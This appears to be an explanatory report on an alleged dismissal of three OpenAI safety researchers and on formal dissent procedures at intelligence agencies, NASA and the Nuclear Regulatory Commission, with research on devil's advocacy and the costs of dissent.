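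In the summer Balesni had argued inside OpenAI that AI companies should agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot read. He says he discussed the proposal with a board member and a senior executive. He also says he shared a version without company secrets with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, after OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, and had complained internally that METR would not get enough access. METR had hired Greenblatt to help, and Korbak communicated with him on OpenAI's Slack and the messaging app Signal.

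On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's model Astra used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking, and OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. According to Hindustan Times, security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. OpenAI dismissed all three a week later.

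The researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company, and deny being the source for The Information. Greenblatt also denies leaking to it. The three say OpenAI gave each of them a different reason for the dismissal. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was because of how he had communicated with METR, and that "nothing was put in writing". Balesni said OpenAI told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said OpenAI told her it was because she had accessed an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked, and that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it herself.

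Korbak believes OpenAI dismissed him for warning that people were losing the ability to monitor AI agents. In a statement quoted in the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Balesni wrote that the three researchers lost their jobs for putting safety before OpenAI's near-term corporate interests.

In a note on 9 October, which Financial Express printed in full, OpenAI's research leaders wrote that an investigation had found breaches of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. They added, "We have not and do not terminate any of our employees for raising concerns." A spokeswoman later said that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to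 the email account, which leaves it unclear what Wang had done wrong.

OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled, who received it or what harm followed. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell whether the company punished a real breach, used a minor one as an excuse, or misunderstood conduct that it had approved. The researchers' prominence as critics is consistent with both a real breach and an excuse, because people who work closely with outside evaluators have more opportunities to break confidentiality rules and also give a company more reasons to want them gone. The deleted messages might have settled part of the dispute in either side's favour.

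OpenAI had tolerated some criticism. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes an earlier public post in which Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and happy that he was allowed to say so. But the company had dismissed safety researchers over alleged leaks before. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reports that it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in 2024. Aschenbrenner's later account, which also gives only one side, is that his alleged leak was a document about safety preparations that he had checked for sensitive material and then sent to three outside researchers for comment.

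The dismissals may affect other staff in the same way whoever is right. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes the researchers' worry that employees are now "unclear on where they stand". Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to talk to outsiders or raise concerns. He has an interest in saying so, but the fear would be reasonable. If a company dismisses its main contact with an evaluator without explaining which message was unacceptable, other staff are safest saying less to evaluators.

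On 29 October, 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked Sam Altman what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissing them. They wanted answers by 13 November, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. A lawsuit under SB 53 might produce more detail than a letter, because the law puts a burden of proof on employers. But the researchers would first have to show that their internal warnings met the law's definition of a danger or a breach, and the law does not protect talking to METR.

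### Formal dissent in other organisations

American intelligence agencies, NASA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) all treat some disagreement as a normal part of technical work. A dissenter in these organisations doesn't have to accuse anyone of misconduct.

| Procedure | Who can use it | What happens to the objection |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative view in an intelligence estimate | An agency | It appears in the estimate, next to the main judgement |
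| NASA's formal dissent | Anyone working on the project | Both sides write down the agreed facts and their positions, and a more senior manager decides |
| NRC non-concurrence | An employee involved in preparing a document | Managers reply in writing, and the exchange stays with the document |
| NRC differing professional opinion | Any employee who disagrees with an established agency position | A panel that has not worked on the issue reviews it, a senior official decides, and the employee can appeal |

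Alternative views are the closest match for a dispute about how confidently to word a finding. They can carry a specialist's doubt to senior leaders, as the Energy Department's dissent on Iraq's aluminium tubes did in the classified estimate. But an analyst cannot insist on one if their own agency disagrees. ICD 203, the American standard for intelligence reports, partly addresses this by requiring each agency to have someone who handles analysts' complaints that a report breaks the standard. An AI company could easily create the same role if it first adopted a standard for wording.

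Dissenters can also be wrong, or have interests of their own. In September 1961 the American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had 10 to 25 intercontinental missile launchers. Air Force intelligence dissented and argued for a much higher number, which would have strengthened the case for more American missiles. The Soviet Union is now thought to have had about four launchers.

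NASA goes further by giving some specialists authority of their own. After the loss of Columbia, the accident investigators recommended an independent technical authority that would own the technical requirements, approve any waiver of them, and have no responsibility for schedule or cost. NASA now has separate authorities for engineering, safety and health. An engineer who thinks part of a spacecraft is unsafe can appeal to someone who is not judged on whether it launches on time.

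### Do these procedures change decisions?

The evidence consists mostly of individual cases. Before the shuttle Discovery flew in July 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its chief safety officer both went on record against launching, because foam could still come off parts of the fuel tank. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, heard their objections and decided to launch. He reasoned that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged, and that a delay would put pressure on later flights. The two officials thought the risk was more to the shuttle than to the crew, so they did not appeal, and Discovery returned safely.

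The dissent did not change Griffin's decision, but it meant that he knew what objections he was overriding and had to defend his reasons in public. The top officials in the Challenger case did not know about the objections when they approved the launch.

Specialists at NASA changed a launch decision in February 2009. A piece of a fuel valve had broken off during the previous shuttle flight, and engineers could not say how much damage another fragment might do. After a long review with open disagreement, managers postponed the next launch. NASA flew the mission in March, once further tests and analysis had given the engineers more confidence. NASA uses this as a teaching case, so it may not be typical.

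At the NRC, Michael Peck, a former inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, filed a differing professional opinion in 2013. He argued that the plant should stop operating until its owner showed that its equipment could withstand earthquakes on nearby, recently studied faults. The agency rejected his argument in 2014, and then his appeal. It published the documents, so anyone can compare his reasons with the agency's. None of the AI companies' frameworks promises a dissenting tester this combination of review, appeal and publication.

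Staff who have a right to dissent may still be afraid to use it. In 2018 the NRC published an internal study of reprisals and their chilling effect on people who had raised differing views, which suggests that its procedures had not solved the problem. A company that counted formal dissents could also misread a year without any, which might mean that staff agreed with every decision or that they were afraid to object.

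### Genuine dissent and the devil's advocate

Some organisations avoid the personal risk of dissenting by assigning someone to argue the other side. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested whether this works as well as real disagreement. Participants faced either a person who truly held a minority view or a person playing devil's advocate. The study used three versions of the devil's advocate role, which differed in what participants knew about the advocate's real opinion. Genuine dissent led to more and better solutions than any version of the role.

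*Improving Decision Making by Means of Dissent* (Nemeth and colleagues, 2001) reports a related experiment, which found that a devil's advocate could lead people to think of more arguments for the view they already held. One explanation is that people treat the performance as an exercise, answer the objections, and become more confident because they feel they have considered the other side.

Assigned critics are better than none in some settings. A 1990 meta-analysis by Charles Schwenk found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than relying on an expert's recommendation. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) put about 200 employees and managers into groups of three to make an investment decision. Groups that agreed from the start mostly looked for information that supported their choice. Genuine disagreement reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did.

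These were short exercises, and nobody's career depended on them. They also measured how well groups thought and searched for information, not whether a chief executive would change a decision. The experiments on the deaf effect suggest that decision-makers may give a warning more weight if reporting is part of the messenger's job. A company could get both advantages by giving a tester who really disagrees an official place on the agenda. If two of six testers think a model may have crossed a threshold, one of them should present that case to the chief executive, rather than a colleague assigned to argue it.

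### What dissent costs

The most obvious drawback of letting staff contest a conclusion is delay, which depends on how much power each dissenter has. Suppose any one of six testers could stop a release, and each would wrongly object to 5% of harmless models. If they made their mistakes independently, about 26% of harmless models would face a needless delay (1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.26). A right to a written reply causes much less delay because the release can go ahead while the dissent stays on record. But it gives no protection if leaders reply carelessly, so a company might combine it with a short, fixed delay when several testers object.

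Wider discussion also increases the risk of leaks. Reporters obtained Peck's objection while the NRC was still considering his appeal. The publicity probably did little harm, but a leaked dissent about a biological test might reveal how a model helped with a dangerous procedure. AI companies also have commercial secrets, so OpenAI's wish to control what staff tell outsiders is not in itself suspicious. Written rules would serve companies and staff better than an unexplained dismissal. They could name the approved channels, the subjects staff must not discuss, and someone who will answer questions quickly.

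Formal procedures can also blur who is responsible. A chief executive may examine a finding less closely if a technical authority has approved it, while the authority may assume that the chief executive will consider whatever it has missed. Testers may start to protect themselves by filing a dissent on every doubtful model, and leaders would then learn little from the dissents. Asking each dissenter for a probability, and for the result that would change their mind, would make these defensive objections easier to recognise. The person who makes the final decision should sign a reply to the strongest objection, so that nobody can later blame the procedure for the decision.
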